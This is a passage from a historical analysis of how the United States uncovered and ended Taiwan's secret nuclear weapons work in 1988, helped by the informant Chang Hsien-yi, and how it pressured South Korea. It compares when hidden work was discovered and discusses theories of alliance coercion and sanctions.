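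Cost was part of the reason for the delay. Negroponte estimated that moving all the fuel would cost about $100 million. The 1982 agreement settled who would pay for the rods of Canadian origin, which accounted for about $20 million, but not for the rest, and he expected the talks on that to be difficult. He suggested raising the matter informally that spring, during what he expected to be "very upbeat discussions" about nuclear cooperation. He also judged the safeguards on the reactor "adequate".

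Taiwan still needed a way to extract the plutonium from the rods, and in the 1980s it was secretly building a relatively large separation plant to do so. It illicitly bought equipment and expertise piece by piece, mainly from European suppliers, for separating plutonium and for laboratories that could turn it into metal. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997), from the Institute for Science and International Security, noted that plutonium metal is harder to explain away than separated plutonium because it has few civilian uses.

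Because Taiwan could not conduct a nuclear test, its scientists eventually used supercomputers to model nuclear explosions. They also set off high explosives at several sites and carried out "cold" tests, which try out parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. Inspectors who counted fuel would not have found any of this work.

Chang led the work on the computer codes. He had earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at the University of Tennessee in 1976 and returned to INER in 1977, the year Taiwan accepted the American limits. Cheung does not say exactly when the simulations began, but the pause in weapon design may have been short.

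Washington had prevented Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead to China, so the military planned to use an aircraft, the Indigenous Defense Fighter, with a small bomb hidden in a modified fuel tank. Taiwan was developing the fighter with American help, but the Americans did not know it was meant to carry a nuclear weapon. Chang described the plan in his oral history, and *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* reported it. The Chungshan Institute chose this fighter because Taiwan could adjust its range without consulting another government. The institute wanted a range of 1,000 kilometres but expected 800 with the weapon on board. The pilot would be an unmarried man with no family. His commanders would tell him that he would probably not come back, but not that he was carrying a nuclear weapon.

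Only Chang's testimony supports the details about the pilot. After the book appeared, a senior official at Taiwan's defence ministry replied that Taiwan does not make, own or use nuclear weapons and so could not attack China with them. That answer describes policy in 2017 and does not address what the military planned in the 1980s.

Albright told Cheung that Taiwan's cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that American officials did not know how to get past them. This fits Negroponte's memorandum, in which he was pleased that the reactor now had an "acceptable research program" with American participation. Washington used such cooperation partly to keep track of what Taiwan's nuclear scientists were doing, but by 1986 it was learning more from Chang.

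### Chang and the CIA

Chang joined the Chungshan Institute as an army captain in about 1967, and it sent him to train at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Taiwan said its nuclear research was peaceful, but Chang told Cheung that all the students it sent to America knew they were there to learn skills for making weapons, though nobody put this in writing. In 1969 or 1970 a man telephoned him at Oak Ridge, said he was with a company interested in nuclear power and offered to take him to lunch. Chang declined, and learned years later that the caller worked for the CIA.

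The sources give different dates for Chang's recruitment. In Cheung's account, CIA officers approached Chang again when he visited the United States in 1980 and gave him a thorough lie-detector test to make sure he was not a double agent. He did occasional tasks for them before becoming a regular informant in 1984. Lo and Chung, citing the oral history, date the first contact to 1982 and say that the agency set up a task force on Taiwan's nuclear work after he passed the test. Chang was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and recruitment in stages could easily produce several starting dates. Whichever date is used, the CIA had a source near the top of INER for years before Washington acted.

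A case officer whom Chang knew as "Mark" met him every two or three months at safe houses around Taipei, including a flat near the Shilin night market, and wrote his answers in a notebook. They mostly discussed what the government was buying for the program and what officials said in meetings. Chang also described INER's latest projects, photographed sensitive documents and confirmed intelligence that the CIA had obtained from other sources.

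Chang has given several reasons for informing. He took seriously the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's warning that Beijing would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and he did not want Chinese people on the two sides of the strait to kill each other. At the launch of his oral history, he said he had feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons", according to the Taipei Times (2017). He told the BBC, in *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, that he thought they would try to retake the mainland.

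Chang has also cited the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The BBC reported that the accident first made him question the program, but he had begun informing before then. Cheung's account that Chernobyl strengthened a view Chang already held fits the dates better. Chang also told the BBC that his most important reason for agreeing was that the Americans took great trouble to assure him of his safety. This motive is perhaps more believable than the others because it is less flattering.

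Chang's most serious allegation is that Madame Chiang Kai-shek, the president's stepmother, and generals loyal to her set up a separate chain of command to speed up the bomb. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2017) also suggested that the ambitious people he feared may have been powerful figures in the military. If Chang is right, President Chiang may not have controlled the whole program. But the claim rests on Chang's word, and it would make his own conduct look better.

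### When did he leave?

The better evidence suggests that Chang left Taiwan in January 1988. By his account, his wife took their three children to Japan on 8 January and he flew out the next day. In March, when Defence Minister Cheng Wei-yuan disclosed a warrant for Chang's arrest, the press reported that Chang had been missing since January (Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1988). Burr's 1999 collection of documents gives 1987 as the year he left, and some accounts say December 1987.

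One official source seems to support the earlier year. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), a list of declassified State Department papers, includes a paper about a New York Times article on Chang and dates it 24 March 1987. The year is almost certainly a mistake, because the Los Angeles Times summarised a New York Times story on the case on 24 March 1988. Some writers may also have confused Chang's departure with the American decision to close the program, which Albright and Stricker place in 1987.

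Military officers could not leave Taiwan without permission, so the CIA gave Chang a false passport and a cover job with a company registered in the United States. He flew from Kaohsiung through Hong Kong to Seattle. His wife, Betty, did not know about his work for the CIA and thought the family's trip was a trial run for a possible move to America. In Tokyo a woman handed her a letter in which Chang told her she would never return to Taiwan. The family first lived in a safe house in Virginia because the Americans feared that Taiwanese agents or extremists might try to kill him.

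Taipei newspapers claimed that Chang had fled with confidential blueprints. He denies taking a single document and says that the Americans "had all the evidence" and needed him only to corroborate it. His denial is consistent with Cheung's report that Chang had photographed documents, since he could have handed over the photographs in Taipei long before he left.

### Why Washington acted in January

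The CIA removed Chang because his information had become too specific to use safely while he was in Taiwan. According to The Diplomat, American officials believed that Taiwanese intelligence could trace it to him, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments. Once he had left, Washington could confront Taipei with what it knew.

The Reagan administration acted when it did because Chiang Ching-kuo was dying. Taiwan was also moving from martial law towards elections, and the administration feared that General Hau would seize power during the transition and order the scientists to build weapons. The BBC reports that American officials expected Hau to be the next president. A hostile or reckless successor was a greater concern because, if INER reached the target Hau had set in 1985, a new ruler could have had a bomb within months of asking for one. The discovery of the hidden plutonium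 plant made that more likely, and Albright and Stricker cite it as another reason for the American decision.

Ordeman thinks they should also have considered the Donggang Incident of 1987, in which Taiwanese soldiers killed Vietnamese refugees, but he does not explain how it influenced Washington. China was another concern. American and Chinese officials had been sharing limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities at meetings called "Opera Organizations", so Beijing also knew something about the program, although Taiwan relied on keeping it secret from both governments.

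Chiang died on 13 January, four days after Chang left. Vice-President Lee Teng-hui succeeded him, and Hau did not take power. Sources differ on whether Washington first acted before or after the death. The book's publisher says the United States used its evidence "literally days before" Chiang died, whereas Cheung writes that it seized the opportunity created by his death to press Lee. Both could be right if American officials raised the evidence with Taiwan's government between 9 and 13 January and obtained Lee's agreement afterwards.

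The United States continued routine nuclear business with Taiwan until January 1988. The National Archives list, which gives only titles and dates, includes a November 1987 meeting at Brookhaven, an American national laboratory, about improving the research reactor. It also includes a 22 December paper on help with converting the reactor to other fuel, and a draft agreement on moving more of the used fuel, dated 7 January 1988, two days before Chang's flight. Perhaps the officials handling these talks did not know that the reactor was about to close, or they may have kept talking to avoid alerting Taipei.

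### What Lee had to accept

The US demands to Lee are known mostly from what Taiwan did afterward. The Americans wanted Taiwan to end every activity that could contribute to a weapon. Taiwan had to stop work on the hidden plant and make it unusable, shut down the reactor permanently, and give up its heavy water and used fuel. In 1977 Washington had been willing to let the reactor restart under new conditions, but in 1988 it no longer offered that choice. According to the BBC, Taiwan agreed within a month.

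The restrictions that grew out of the 1977 agreement also came to ban nuclear research in military programs and classified military research in nuclear ones. This addressed a weakness of the American visits of the 1970s, since INER and its military neighbour were hard to tell apart. Lo and Chung even describe Chang as deputy director of the Chungshan Institute's "First Institute", which was apparently INER under its military name. Once the two kinds of research were formally separated, inspectors could treat any overlap as a violation without having to prove its purpose.

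By late March 1988 Taiwan had stopped building the plant, and the State Department was discussing with the IAEA how to apply safeguards while the reactor was decommissioned. The New York Times story made all this public. The Los Angeles Times summary calls the closed reactor Taiwan's "largest civilian nuclear reactor", which presumably means the research reactor rather than a power station.

American specialists came to dismantle the separation plant, and Taiwan then filled it with concrete. According to Albright and Stricker, this took fifty concrete trucks and most of the island's concrete output for a day. Taiwan could have put new equipment in an empty building, but building another plant would probably have been easier than digging this one out.

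Taiwan appears to have shipped heavy water to the United States in early summer, based on State Department papers from May and June. The reactor could not run on natural uranium again without it. In September the department looked into reports that France might supply nuclear technology to Taiwan, and in October it dealt with visits to the Chungshan Institute's facilities. The Americans had also discussed a visit there in May 1986, during the secret work, so access alone had not been enough to expose it.

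Taiwan completed the other basic steps in less than a year, but removing the vast majority of the used fuel took a few years. The US Energy Department had completed an environmental assessment for shipping the fuel by December 1986, and it prepared another, *Shipment of Taiwanese research reactor spent nuclear fuel (Phase 2)*, for a second round. The Diplomat reports that by late 1988 American officials no longer had significant concerns about the program.

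The State Department had tried to spare Taiwan embarrassment by avoiding a public scandal, not seeking a private confession, and keeping the matter out of international forums. The press made the matter public in March, but Taiwan never had to admit what it had been doing and kept denying that it had planned to make nuclear weapons. In 1997 the Institute for Science and International Security was still urging it to reveal its past activities. Avoiding a confession probably helped Lee to comply quickly, but it also left historians dependent on accounts from Chang and the Americans.

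### How close was Taiwan?

According to the BBC, Taiwan was still one or two years from completing a bomb. David Ho, another scientist in the program, also believes it was close to success, according to *核彈MIT*, a review of his book in Thinking Taiwan. Writing in 2007, before the National Security Archive published its 2019 collection, Burr described the events of 1988 more mildly, as another "flap" over reprocessing that the two governments soon settled.

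Hau's account makes the program sound more advanced. In January 2000 he said publicly that Taiwan had never conducted a nuclear test, but that researchers at the Chungshan Institute had used data they had acquired on nuclear explosions to simulate tests on a computer. "We are similar to Israel in this respect," he added, according to the Taipei Times.

The comparison with Israel holds only for the lack of tests, since Israel is widely believed to possess nuclear weapons and Taiwan had none. Hau did not say when the research had succeeded, although the newspaper suggested the late 1970s or early 1980s. If that is right, he can only have meant the simulations, because he would have had no reason to order INER in 1985 to develop the ability to produce weapons if it already had that ability.

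The Diplomat's summary of American documents suggests that Taiwan's government wanted to be able to produce a nuclear device but had no specific intention of producing one. This does not contradict Chang, who described preparations and never claimed that Chiang had ordered a bomb. "One or two years" is therefore better read as the time Taiwan would have needed if its leaders had decided to build one.

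In January 1988 Taiwan had almost certainly not reached Hau's target of three to six months. It had worked on weapon design for years and had a large stock of used fuel, but its plant for separating the plutonium was unfinished. The IAEA had also installed extra cameras at the reactor, so technicians would have had to remove the fuel undetected or accept that inspectors would notice. They would then have had to run a new plant successfully, make plutonium metal and assemble an untested device. All this could plausibly have taken one or two years, but that estimate depends heavily on how soon the plant would have worked.

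### Was Chang a traitor?

Taiwan's military listed Chang as a fugitive. The arrest warrant expired in 2000, but he has never returned, and he missed the last years of his parents' lives. His oral history, published in December 2016, revived the argument about him. Chang Jung-feng, a former member of Lee Teng-hui's national security team, told the Taipei Times that the defection was a betrayal and had left Taiwan without significant weapons to deter China. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes nuclear weapons, said that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven", whatever one's politics.

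Chang's critics have a strong case that he breached his duty, since he was a serving colonel who passed secrets to a foreign intelligence agency for at least four years. He answers that he betrayed nobody, acted for the good of Taiwan's people, and followed Chiang Ching-kuo's policy. Chiang had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but Taiwan built the hidden plant while Chiang was president. Unless Madame Chiang's generals really kept it from him, Chang was obstructing his government's policy.

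Albright and Stricker call Chang a patriot and want Taiwan to recognise his heroism. Their case depends on what a successful program could have led to. Albright told Cheung that it would have made a Chinese attack more likely, and that Washington might have reduced its commitment to Taiwan or its military aid once it found out. Su added that Taiwan can now use precise conventional missiles for much of what it had wanted small nuclear weapons to do.

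Others think the loss was real. Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University, considers Chang a traitor because nuclear weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. A Taipei Times columnist wrote in 2021 that the defection was one reason Taiwan had no nuclear deterrent in its latest crisis with China. Another columnist complained in the same paper in 2019 that the United States had used its greater power to strip the island of strategic capabilities. Chang's information did help to end Taiwan's nuclear option, but Taiwan might have lost that option even without him, since the Americans already had other intelligence and had caught Taiwan four times in the 1970s.

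Ordeman disputes the claim that Taiwan is no less secure without the bomb. He argues that China could not have invaded in 1987, that Taiwan soon became a democracy, and that Washington could have kept the program under responsible control until then and might even have traded it for North Korea's. His argument benefits from hindsight. In January 1988 nobody in Washington could know that Taiwan's transition would go well, and officials had specific reasons to fear it would not. To supervise the program as he suggests, they would have had to leave a nearly complete weapons capability with the army whose commander they thought might seize power.

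## Did the pressure stop the work or only hide it?

In both South Korea and Taiwan, sensitive nuclear work came to light after the government had agreed to stop. Whether the pressure succeeded depends largely on what the laboratories did between each promise and the next discovery.

Weapons work under outside pressure can end, pause or continue better hidden. It ends when a government gives up a project for good, which is easiest to believe once the plant is dismantled and the material removed. It pauses when the work stops but the people, equipment and ambition remain, so it can restart. It continues better hidden when leaders promise to stop but the work goes on at another site, on a smaller scale or under a more innocent description.

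American officials often could not tell whether work had paused or was continuing in secret. In November 1976, two months after Chiang Ching-kuo's pledge, a Taiwanese ambassador named Shen told Leonard Unger that his government "would be stupid" to seek reprocessing facilities now, according to a memorandum that Burr published. By January the Americans had learned of Taiwan's contacts with a Dutch company. Taiwan may have resumed the Dutch talks soon after the pledge, or it may never have broken them off, since one of the cables that had raised the alarm in July 1976 came from the US embassy in the Netherlands.

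### How long the work stayed secret

The table lists the main episodes. The dates for Taiwan come mostly from the American documents Burr has collected, and those for South Korea's later experiments from the IAEA. The gap is the number of calendar years from the start of the work to its discovery. "Up to" means that only the earliest possible start is known.

| Work | Began | Discovery | Gap (years) | Pressure | What came next |
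|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: reactor from Siemens | After October 1964 | West German officials and a Taipei professor, 1966 | Up to 2 | Washington asks only for safeguards | Canadian research reactor, 1969 |
| Taiwan: reprocessing plant from UHDE | By 1972 | West German diplomat, November 1972 | Not known | Protests in Bonn and Taipei | Talks with Belgian and French firms |
| Taiwan: talks with Belgian and French firms | Probably 1973 | Undisclosed source, October 1973 | Probably under 1 | Visiting American team warns the foreign minister | New negotiations by mid-1976 |
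| Taiwan: another reprocessing plant | By mid-1976 | US embassies and the IAEA, summer 1976 | Not known | Formal demand, then Chiang's pledge | Dutch contacts, found by January 1977 |
| Taiwan: uninspected exit from the fuel pond | 1973 at the earliest | Probably an IAEA inspector, early 1977 | Up to 4 | Demands of March 1977; reactor shut | Reactor restarts in 1978 |
| Taiwan: laser research at the Chungshan Institute | Not known | American team, July 1978 | Not known | Threat to end nuclear exports | No further laser enrichment work known |
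| Taiwan: hidden separation plant | 1987, or earlier in the 1980s | Chang Hsien-yi, by January 1988 | About 1 if begun in 1987 | Plant and reactor closed | Nothing known |
| South Korea: French reprocessing plant | 1972 | US mission to the IAEA and a French diplomat, 1974 | 2 | Threat to a reactor loan; plant cancelled | Small plutonium experiment, 1982 |
| South Korea: warhead design | 1972 (one physicist); December 1974 (full team) | US embassy and CIA, 1974–75 | Up to 3 | Warnings about the alliance; suspended December 1976 | Missile work resumes, September 1977 |
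| South Korea: chemical enrichment | 1979 | Declared after an IAEA question, October 2004 | 25 | IAEA board's rebuke, 2004 | Nothing known |
| South Korea: plutonium separation | 1982 | IAEA samples, 1997; admitted March 2004 | 15 to the first trace, 22 to the admission | IAEA board's rebuke, 2004 | Nothing known |
| South Korea: laser enrichment | 2000 | Declared to the IAEA, August 2004 | 4 | IAEA board's rebuke, 2004 | Nothing known |

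Where the dates are known, Washington usually learned of the large projects within about three years, while South Korea's laboratory experiments stayed secret for 4 to 25 years. Size probably explains much of the difference. A government that buys a reprocessing plant has to deal with a foreign seller and usually with that seller's government, whereas the chemical enrichment experiment needed only a little uranium powder and some laboratory equipment.

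For the laser experiments, the gap is four years if counted from the enrichment itself, but eleven if counted from 1993, when KAERI began evaporating uranium for related tests. The IAEA found that South Korea should have reported that uranium too.

The uncertainty is greater for Taiwan's hidden plant. Burr wrote in 1999 that Taiwan began to develop it in 1987. If so, Washington found it almost at once. The Institute for Science and International Security says only that Taiwan was building it in the 1980s. General Hau's 1985 order would fit an earlier start.

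After Taiwan's promise of February 1973, the next discovery came eight months later. After the foreign minister repeated the promise that November, more than two and a half years passed before another discovery. The next ones came less than four months after the pledge of September 1976 and fifteen months after the agreement of April 1977. After Chiang's letter of September 1978, the next known confrontation came more than nine years later. Taiwan may have kept to the terms of 1977 and 1978 for some of that time, but it had also become better at hiding its work.

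### Who found out

Supplier governments often gave the earliest warnings. In March 1966 West German foreign ministry officials asked the US embassy in Bonn whether Washington objected to the Siemens reactor. West German and French diplomats later disclosed the talks about reprocessing plants for Taiwan and South Korea. In 1969 Taiwan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from the United States itself, and the Nixon administration vetoed the sale, according to Burr. Such warnings came before anyone had built anything, so Taipei and Seoul had less to lose by giving way.

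Embassies mostly passed on what other people told them. In April 1966 an official of Taiwan's power company asked an IAEA team studying sites for two civilian reactors to look at a site for an additional one. The military turned out to be behind the request, and an American member of the team, John McCullen, took his concerns to the embassy. Burr argues that Taiwan was "relatively transparent" because foreign diplomats and some of its own elite were willing to talk. Some of what they said was wrong, and in 1973 American officials had to dismiss a rumour about a Japanese nuclear weapons factory.

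Inspectors could find evidence only in places they were allowed to enter, and they were sometimes slow to act on what they found. South Korea separated its plutonium in a building that the IAEA already inspected. The agency's routine sampling of hot cells was still fairly new in 1997, so the agency treated the first traces of plutonium cautiously and waited two years before raising them with Seoul. It learned of the chemical enrichment by asking South Korea about information from open sources. American teams had wider access in Taiwan and found the laser research in 1978, but they missed the hidden plant.

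Newspapers were seldom the first to discover anything. The *Washington Post* published its 1976 story after US embassies had reported Taiwan's negotiations, and the *New York Times* article of March 1988 appeared after Taiwan had stopped building the hidden plant. Press coverage mainly made it harder for either government to treat the matter as a private misunderstanding.

An informant could report on decisions, designs and purchases before there was any plutonium to measure. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington learned of the hidden plant from Chang. Burr recounts that American officials visited INER soon after Chang disappeared and found a hot cell there. They presumably knew where to look. The computer simulations would have been even harder to discover from outside.

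### What the pressure prevented

The best argument that the pressure worked is that Washington blocked each large source of separated plutonium it discovered, from the UHDE plant in 1973 to the hidden plant in 1988. South Korea also negotiated with Belgium in 1975 for a facility to make mixed plutonium and uranium fuel. According to Hayes and Moon, the CIA thought this facility would have supplied the last missing step in handling used fuel. The United States and Canada used their influence over the financing of South Korea's power reactors to force Seoul to drop the facility.

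The remaining work was very small in scale. South Korea's experiment yielded less than a hundred-thousandth of the plutonium needed for a bomb. According to Burr, Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium at the INER hot cell in 1988.

Taiwan also lost time. In 1974 the CIA expected it to be able to make a device in about five years, or around 1979. In early 1988 it was still perhaps one or two years away. If both estimates were roughly right, the program had fallen about ten years behind. In 1997 the Institute for Science and International Security credited the United States and the IAEA with a "powerful set of constraints" on Taiwan.

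Pressure did not cause all of the delay. South Korea's warhead team was performing badly, and Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb at short notice rather than to have one. But a completed reprocessing plant could still have produced plutonium in either country, and South Korea could have stockpiled it while its designers improved.

### What the pressure may have taught

As early as July 1975, American officials expected Park's program to go further underground if he lost the French plant.

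South Korea's missile engineers took precautions against discovery. They decided against using technology from American firms to improve the Nike Hercules's tracking radar because it would "run too high a risk of exposing the program", according to the CIA study that Hayes and Moon quote. Instead, they upgraded the missile's onboard guidance with modern electronics.

Taiwan changed its methods too. In the early 1970s it tried to buy complete reprocessing plants from foreign companies, and in the 1980s it collected equipment for its hidden plant piece by piece. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's summary, David Albright and Andrea Stricker's book describes the "extreme measures" Taiwan used to disguise weapons work as civilian nuclear research or non-nuclear military research.

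Both governments were hiding work before Washington put much pressure on them. By 1966 Taiwan had tried and failed to get nuclear materials from Israel, and the State Department was already questioning the secrecy around the Siemens purchase. The power company's request to the IAEA team that year had a hidden military purpose. By 1972 Taiwan had equipped its small reprocessing laboratory with parts from the United States, France, West Germany and elsewhere, so buying equipment in pieces was not a new tactic. In South Korea a physicist was working on a bomb design in 1972, two years before the embassy in Seoul began to suspect a program.

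US pressure made concealment more necessary, because neither government could still buy a plant openly and call it civilian, but it did not teach them to conceal. It probably wasn't why Taiwan relied on computers, since Taiwan had ruled out a full-scale test for other reasons.

Chang's role in 1988 is a more serious problem for the view that pressure worked. Taiwan had nearly finished a separation plant even though IAEA inspectors were monitoring its reactor and American scientists were cooperating with INER. The National Security Archive credits the CIA's removal of Chang from Taiwan with forcing the island to turn its research away from weapons. Without him, inspectors might still have noticed when technicians took fuel from the reactor's storage to supply the plant. But by then Taiwan could have been within months of a bomb, and Washington would have had much less time to act.

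Still, Chang could only tell the Americans what was happening. The closure also depended on Washington's power to make Taipei comply. The earlier pressure had helped too, because Taiwan had no second reprocessing plant to fall back on.

The pressure seems to have stopped some of the work and only hidden some of it. Taiwan kept looking for a reprocessing plant after its promises of 1973, and possibly after its promise of 1976. The 1977 agreement did pause Taiwan's weapons work, but the work ended for good only in 1988, as far as anyone knows. South Korea suspended warhead design in 1976, and there is no sign that it resumed, but its missile work stopped for only nine months. South Korea also hid its 1982 plutonium experiment, though that may not have been weapons work.

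### Hiding from a protector

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang offers a way to understand this mixture. He argues that governments choose among four broad strategies. Some hedge, while others sprint, working as fast as they can because they do not expect anyone to stop them. Others, such as Israel and Pakistan, follow what he calls sheltered pursuit, building a weapon while a great power tolerates the effort and shields it from others. The rest hide because they fear attack or coercion, putting secrecy ahead of speed in the hope of revealing a finished weapon.

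Narang classifies Taiwan as a hider, along with Iraq and South Africa. South Africa was the only one of his hiders to obtain a bomb. Hiding is slow because the builders must keep facilities small or disguised and buy supplies indirectly, and it can fail completely if one person talks.

Some of Park's staff in South Korea took encouragement from Israel's example and seem to have hoped for what Narang calls shelter, meaning US protection for the program. Once Washington made clear that it would not provide this, Seoul could stop, hedge or hide, and after 1976 it mostly hedged.

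Taiwan combined hedging and hiding. The Diplomat describes its aim of being able to build a bomb on demand, which was a form of hedging. A government that hedges for deterrence or bargaining may want others to know about it, but Taiwan had to keep its preparations secret, above all from the United States, which protected it.

If Narang is right that hiding a nuclear program makes it smaller, slower and more likely to fail, pressure that drives a program underground also hinders it. But the protector then learns less about a program that may be getting closer to a weapon. Taiwan in the 1980s shows both effects. It still had no working separation plant ten years after the 1977 agreement, but Washington needed an official inside INER to learn how far the work had gone.

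### Work that nobody found

The table includes only work that someone discovered. Any projects that stayed secret are missing, which makes detection look faster and more reliable than it was. The table may also include work that had no military purpose. When the State Department objected to Taiwan's laser research in 1978, it conceded that some of the work might fall in a "grey area", and South Korea has always described its experiments as scientific curiosity or civilian research.

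South Korea's record looked much better before 2004 than it does now. According to the Nautilus Institute, most analysts had assumed that Seoul would keep strictly to its safeguards obligations because it gained so much from being trusted. In 1978 the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was trying to acquire an enrichment capability. KAERI started its chemical enrichment experiment the next year, and the IAEA later learned that the institute had been developing a laser method of separating isotopes since the 1970s. If Seoul had put off the additional protocol that led it to disclose its 2000 enrichment experiment, that experiment might still be secret.

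In 1973, State Department scientists studying Taiwan called this problem the "difficulty of negative proofs". Some evidence that might help is missing or closed. South Korean officials say no operating records survive from the plutonium experiment. A National Archives list of State Department papers on Taiwan's nuclear program has four entries from the 1980s whose titles are still classified.

Inspectors can set some limits on what they may have missed. Enough plutonium for a bomb has to come from a large quantity of used fuel, which they can count and seal, and separating the plutonium leaves traces. The IAEA could confirm from its samples that South Korea's plutonium experiment took place no later than 1982. It has no comparable way to date or even detect a computer model of an explosion. A secret stock of bomb material in either country is therefore much less likely than some design work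 or a few small experiments that went undetected.

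## Why could Seoul and Taipei not refuse, when Pakistan could?

When American officials confronted South Korea and Taiwan with evidence of forbidden work, both governments argued and delayed but eventually gave up most of what the Americans had found. Pakistan refused to give up its program. It had ordered a reprocessing plant from the same French company as South Korea, and after France withdrew from the sale, Pakistan pressed on with enriching uranium. By the late 1980s it could build a bomb, and in 1998 it tested several.

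South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for more than Pakistan did, and they had fewer alternatives. Washington could also punish them more easily. From the end of 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and this need outweighed its objections to a Pakistani bomb. It had no comparable need for South Korea's help in 1975 or Taiwan's in 1977 and 1988.

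### What each stood to lose

*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) puts the number of American troops in South Korea after Nixon's withdrawal at about 40,000, down from 61,000. Economic ties were just as important. Almost all foreign direct investment in South Korea came from the United States and Japan, and the United States accounted for most of the country's debt and trade.

South Korea was particularly vulnerable on energy. Its imports of coal and of petroleum each grew twentyfold between 1960 and 1975. Imports had once met less than a tenth of its energy needs, but by the early 1970s they met more than half. Nuclear power could have reduced this dependence, but the reactors that suited South Korea best were American and ran on low-enriched uranium. The United States supplied the vast majority of that fuel outside the Soviet Union and China. South Korea would therefore have depended on the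 Americans for fuel even if another lender had financed its reactors.

Park faced an uneven choice in 1975. To keep the reprocessing plant, which could not yet give him a weapon, he would have risked losing the Kori-2 power station and its $249 million in loans and guarantees. That sum was about a quarter of Seoul's annual defence budget, and about sixty times what Kissinger's staff thought it would cost to compensate the French for cancelling the plant. It was also more than the $200 million that the CIA had estimated for a small weapons program up to its first test.

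Taiwan had fewer alternatives than South Korea because most governments no longer recognised it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, defiance would have cut Taiwan off from its closest ally, from enriched uranium for its power reactors and from imports essential to its defence and civilian industries. By 1985 six American-designed reactors generated about half of its electricity. In 1977 Taiwan still had a 1954 defence treaty with the United States, but it lapsed after Washington recognised Beijing in 1979. By 1988 the military tie was mainly the supply of American weapons.

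The United States had more specific leverage over the research reactor at INER. Lanoszka writes that Washington forced Taiwan to close it in 1988 by threatening to stop shipments of heavy water, which the leaking reactor needed. Such a threat is easy to carry out because a government can withhold a shipment, loan or export licence without changing the rest of its foreign policy. By contrast, withdrawing troops or ending a treaty would have damaged American interests in the region too.

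### Did Washington have to threaten to leave?

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that protecting an ally may not be enough to keep it from building a bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it. His evidence comes from West Germany, which showed an interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969 even though it had American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil.

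Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, sets out Gerzhoy's reasoning in *Article Review 50* (2016). In Gerzhoy's account, a client in a dangerous region can never be sure that its patron will still protect it in ten or twenty years, so it wants both the alliance and a bomb. The patron therefore threatens to withdraw its protection if the client continues its weapons program, and promises to maintain it if the client stops. The threat works if the client depends heavily on the patron's forces. Gerzhoy counts twelve of twenty-seven American clients as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War while under American protection. Korda (2018) also favours combining threats with assurances, and finds that a patron that relies on only one of them is likely to push its ally into hedging.

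The evidence from Seoul only partly fits this account. Lanoszka looked for a document in which an American official told the South Koreans plainly that a bomb would end the alliance, and found none. Rumsfeld's reported warning of May 1976 comes from an interview that a Korean magazine published in 1995. One historian says Habib threatened to withdraw the American nuclear umbrella, but Habib may have threatened only to remove the nuclear weapons stationed in Korea.

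A note written at the time by the British ambassador in Seoul supports the narrower version. Sneider told the ambassador he had orders to go straight to Park and say that if the plan went ahead, the Americans would end all economic assistance and withdraw their nuclear weapons from Korea. This was harsher than the threat to the Kori-2 loan. Lanoszka finds it believable because Washington could have carried it out while keeping its troops and its treaty. He thinks Park would have had good reason to doubt a threat to end the alliance altogether, because ending it would have destabilised the whole region.

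In 1977 President Carter went further and recommended telling Park that "any move to produce nuclear weapons would terminate our security relationship". Lanoszka calls this threat vacuous, since Carter was already planning to withdraw all US ground troops from South Korea. Park had already suspended the warhead work by then, so the threat cannot have caused the suspension.

Taiwan is harder for Gerzhoy's argument to explain. The United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan in 1979 for reasons unrelated to the island's nuclear work, and so gave up the threat of abandonment that his argument relies on. If that threat had been essential, Washington should have had less power over Taiwan in 1988 than in 1977. Yet the 1988 demands were the harshest, and Taipei met them quickly. Gerzhoy could fairly answer that the United States could still abandon Taiwan in practice, because Taiwan relied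 on American weapons and hoped for American help in a war. But abandonment would then mean withholding arms sales and help that no treaty promised, which is closer to economic pressure than to ending a treaty.

Scholars also disagree about Gerzhoy's main case, West Germany. Miller finds Gerzhoy's account convincing, but Lanoszka thinks domestic politics better explains the country's decisions about the NPT. Lanoszka also finds the theory paradoxical, because a client that wants a bomb for fear of abandonment should want it more when threatened with abandonment.

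### Why sanctions seem to fail

Miller's own explanation centres on economic penalties. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that American sanctions have prevented many nuclear programs, but that most of this success is invisible because governments that expect sanctions and would suffer badly from them never start a program. Those that start anyway tend to be isolated or determined enough to withstand sanctions, so the sanctions Washington does impose usually fail.

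Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, finds that sanctions imposed after a program had started succeeded in only three of twenty-two cases, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Miller names two conditions for success. The threat has to be credible, either because Congress has written it into law or because Washington has already imposed the penalty. The target also has to depend on the United States for trade, aid or troops.

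Miller explains why South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs and then gave way by arguing that they had misjudged the risk. Both began before the laws of the 1970s, when they had little reason to expect punishment, and learned what the penalties would be only once they were committed. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, argues more generally that a credible threat can stop a running program if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions.

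The dates support his account of why Seoul started but complicate his account of why it stopped. Congress passed the Symington Amendment in June 1976, five months after South Korea gave up the French plant. The amendment barred aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology without accepting IAEA safeguards. Park instead faced the loss of the Kori-2 loan, and the Export-Import Bank's promise to Congress made that threat credible much as a law would have, but only for that one transaction.

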